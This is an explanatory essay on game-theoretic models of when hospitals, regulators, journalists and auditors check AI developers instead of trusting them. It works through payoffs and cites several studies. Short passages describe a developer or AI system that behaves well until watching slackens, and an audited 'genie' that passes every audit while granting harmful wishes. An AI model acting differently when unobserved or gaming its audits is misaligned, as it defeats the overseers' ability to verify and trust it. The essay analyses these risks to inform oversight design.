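Each hospital that checks would do better to leave the checking to others. With a safe developer, a hospital gets 3.9 per round if it checks and 4 if it doesn't. One hospital is a tiny part of the developer's business, so if it stops checking, it gains 0.1 and the developer has almost the same reason to be safe as before. Every other hospital can reason the same way. Once fewer than 16% of them are checking, developers do better by being unsafe, and the hospitals that trusted them without checking go from gaining 4 per round to losing 0.8.

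Hospitals won't start checking again straight away either. Against an unsafe developer, a hospital that checks suffers one bad round instead of ten, which saves it 0.72 per round on average. Checking costs 0.1 per round, so it is worthwhile only if more than about 14% of developers are unsafe.

Sharing the cost of checking would solve the problem. If one hospital in six checked every round and all the hospitals split the cost, each would pay less than 0.02 per round. This is a good argument for paying auditors from a common fund, which would also avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a developer pays its own auditor.

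Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 66% of people rely on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy. According to Bailiwick Express' *An untameable beast study reveals growing concerns among AI users*, the same survey, of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found only 46% willing to trust AI systems. So some people must be skipping checks on systems they don't trust, presumably because checking takes time. This is a problem for defining trust as reduced monitoring. The definition is useful for the mathematics, but someone who saw a tired doctor approve a summary without reading it would learn little about whether she trusted it.

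Skipping checks may also spread from person to person. In the simulations of *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), checking collapsed when people could see others using AI output without verifying it, but nearly everyone ended up checking when they could easily see others doing so. This is only a model, but the hospital could act on it with little effort by showing on each summary who compared it with the notes.

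### Checking less after a good record

A hospital can check some rounds instead of all or none. If it checks the first three of ten rounds and then a random quarter of the other seven, it expects to make 3 + 7 × 0.25 = 4.75 checks instead of ten. This cuts the monitoring cost by more than half, so checking becomes worthwhile when only about 7% of developers are unsafe, instead of 14%. The hospital is still tempted to stop checking altogether, but less so, because stopping would save only a little.

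Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, seem to do something similar. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study which found that experienced users approve individual steps less often than beginners do, but interrupt more often when something looks wrong.

*Trust or Check?* makes occasional checking look safer than it is, because the developers it models never change their behaviour, so an unsafe one always fails the first check. A cleverer developer would be careful for three rounds, then cut corners once users checked less often. Perret and colleagues include a player who does this, and compare it to an AI system that behaves well until its developer stops watching closely.

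In the example, such a developer can expect to cheat each occasional checker for about 3.5 rounds before being caught. At 3.5 per round, that earns it about 12 over the last seven rounds, while staying safe would earn it 21. So occasional checks still deter it if everybody makes them. If some users make them and the rest never check, the share of checkers has to be above 28%, instead of the 16% that was enough when developers couldn't change. (If everybody did it, checking about one round in twenty after the first three would be just enough.)

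In the simulations by Perret and colleagues, players who checked less after a good record did well in many kinds of game, even with these cheats around. These trusting players increased cooperation most when the temptation to cheat was strong. But in the game with the strongest temptation, cooperation fell when they cut their later checks from 25% of rounds to 4%.

Checking less had another advantage when players sometimes made honest mistakes. A player who checked every round and retaliated for every failure could ruin a good relationship over a single mistake, while one who checked occasionally often missed the mistake and kept cooperating. Players in the model can't ask each other about mistakes, but a hospital can ask the developer, so it would do better to find them.

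The hospital should also restart its checking when the developer replaces the model. If each round is a month and a new version arrives every six months, the hospital will make an average of 3.75 checks in every six rounds. That is about 63% of the checks it would make if it checked every round, compared with 48% if the model stayed the same for all ten rounds.

### Where the game ends up

*Trust or Check?* assumes that users and developers gradually copy whichever strategies are doing well. It finds three simple outcomes that can last:

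- Developers are unsafe and nobody uses their products. This is stable if unsafe products harm their users.
- Developers are unsafe and everybody uses their products anyway. This is stable if even unsafe products benefit their users and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Developers are safe and everybody uses their products. This is stable if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

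In the example, the good outcome can't last because the penalty (0.5) is smaller than the cost of safety (1). Users stop checking, developers become unsafe, and users leave. If the penalty were 1.5, the good outcome would be stable, but the market might not reach it, because a market where nobody uses AI would also be stable. Checking by users affects which outcome the market reaches.

Checking can also partly make up for a weak penalty if it costs little. *Trust or Check?* reports simulations in which the penalty was only a fifth of the cost of safety. Developers still quickly became safe when the cost of checking was very low. When a check cost 0.5, the market alternated between safety and carelessness, and when it cost 1, nearly everybody stopped using AI. In another version, users learned by trial and error, so a few were always experimenting with different strategies. Safety then persisted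 at higher checking costs, because some users kept checking even when it didn't seem worthwhile. Researchers and journalists who investigate developers for their own reasons may have a similar effect in the real market.

In the stable good outcome, however, users don't check at all, because the penalty alone keeps developers acting safely. This is possible only because the model assumes that every unsafe developer with users is penalized automatically. A real regulator would first have to find out which developers are unsafe, so the checking moves from users to the regulator, whose costs the model leaves out.

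### Could someone else do the checking?

Regulators can neglect their work too. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds regulators as a third group of players, who earn money when people use AI and have to pay to enforce the rules. If people use AI regardless of what regulators do, regulators always do better by not enforcing, and bigger fines for developers don't change this. Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers helps somewhat, but the rewards stop once developers are safe, as the bounties in *Both eyes open* do.

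The more successful remedy was discerning users, who adopt AI only if the regulator has a good record. In one version, a regulator earned 4 from each adoption and enforcement cost 0.5. A regulator that neglected its job would save 0.5 but lose 4, so enforcement, safe development and adoption all spread. When enforcement cost 5, more than the regulator could earn, discerning users weren't enough.

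This supports the idea that verification depends on the verifier's reputation. But the model assumes that everyone who uses AI learns the regulator's record for free. Real users could free-ride here too, leaving others to find out which regulators are good. Not all users have to look, though, because with the same numbers, neglect costs the regulator more than it saves as long as more than an eighth of users would leave. The model also fits a private auditor better than a government agency, whose budget doesn't usually depend on how many people use AI.

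Journalists could do some of the checking where regulation is weak. In the model by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, users can pay for a careful news source or get a free one that is no more accurate than a coin toss. Careful reporting alone can keep AI development fairly safe if it is accurate and cheap enough, and if safety doesn't cost developers too much. But the level of safety keeps rising and falling. When most developers are safe, users stop paying for news and adopt every AI system. Unsafe developers then take advantage of them, which makes careful news valuable again.

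Sometimes the market doesn't recover. In one case, with news that was right 90% of the time, the cycles continued if half the developers were safe at the start, but safety collapsed completely if only 45% were. With other settings, 38.6% of the roughly 1.2 million starting points tested ended in collapse. In simulations where players occasionally tried something new, the market could recover from a collapse, so collapse may not be permanent.

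Perhaps the AI system could check itself. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) imagines a village with two genies. One does whatever will make the wisher feel satisfied. The other first audits each wish for harm to the wisher and the village, and may change or refuse it. Villagers compare experiences and sometimes switch genies. Under certain conditions, there is a tipping point. If enough villagers use the auditing genie, the whole village will very probably come to use it. Otherwise, they drift back to the genie that pleases them.

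The audit doesn't always protect the village, because it may not measure what the villagers care about. In Lewis-Sandy's example, they tell the audited genie that they value honesty above all else. It refuses dishonest wishes but grants greedy ones, which please the wisher and harm everyone else later, and it still passes every audit. The audit can fail this way only when the audited genie is much more useful to individuals than its rival. Otherwise, a badly designed audit makes people reject the genie, and they can at least see that something is wrong. In the model, the village can't switch back once everyone has switched to the audited genie.

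### What these models leave out

The Anh Han worked on four of these five models, and several other researchers worked on more than one, so it isn't surprising that the models mostly agree. None was fitted to data from real AI companies. They are useful for working out what follows from their assumptions, but three of those assumptions fit AI badly.

One assumption is that a check reveals whether a developer is safe. In the first example, suppose each check on an unsafe developer finds the problem only one time in ten. If everyone checks every round, the developer earns 2.28 per round, still less than the 3 it would earn by being safe. But the share of users who have to check to deter it rises from 16% to 41%. If a check finds the problem only one time in a hundred, being unsafe earns 3.35 even when everyone checks, so checking doesn't deter it. A hospital that reads its supplier's safety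 statement every month is probably in this last position when it comes to pathogen testing.

The deterrent effect of checking also depends on users being able to leave after a failure. If contracts keep every customer paying until the ninth round, an unsafe developer earns 3.15 per round, and checking again fails to deter it.

The assumption that matters most for the woman in the distant town is that unsafe AI harms the people who use it. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues say they consider only harm to the immediate user. Lewis-Sandy's villagers do harm one another, but they belong to the same village, hear about the harm, and care about it to some degree. The hospital may never hear about an attack on her town's water supply, or learn which model the attacker used.

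### The hospital and the bystander

The hospital's use of its own summaries is close to the situation in the models, because doctors can recognise most errors and the harm falls on the hospital's own patients. The hospital should check every summary for a while after each new version arrives, and then check a random sample. It should check more where a mistake would be harder to undo, so a summary that affects a drug dose deserves more checking than an appointment letter.

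The hospital can't check for dangerous abilities this way. Each hospital would have to hire its own biologists, and most hospitals would sensibly wait for another to do it. It makes more sense for the hospital to rely on a shared audit and spend its limited time judging the auditor.

Suppose an unsafe model serves its users as well as a safe one and harms only bystanders. Users then gain 4 per round from either model, and they would lose that 4 by leaving. A check costs 0.1 and can't improve their payoff, so self-interested users never check or leave. Making checks cheaper doesn't help, because even a free check wouldn't give them a reason to act. This is the second of the three outcomes, where unsafe AI remains popular, and it lasts as long as the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.

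The woman in the distant town never checks on the developer, so by the game's definition she trusts it completely. But she has no way to check, and nothing to withdraw if she could. Her safety depends on a penalty large enough to deter the developer and on someone whose job is to find out when the developer deserves it. The hospital can help her a little by insisting that the audit it relies on cover dangers to outsiders and that the auditor publish the result. This would cost the hospital far less than doing the tests itself.
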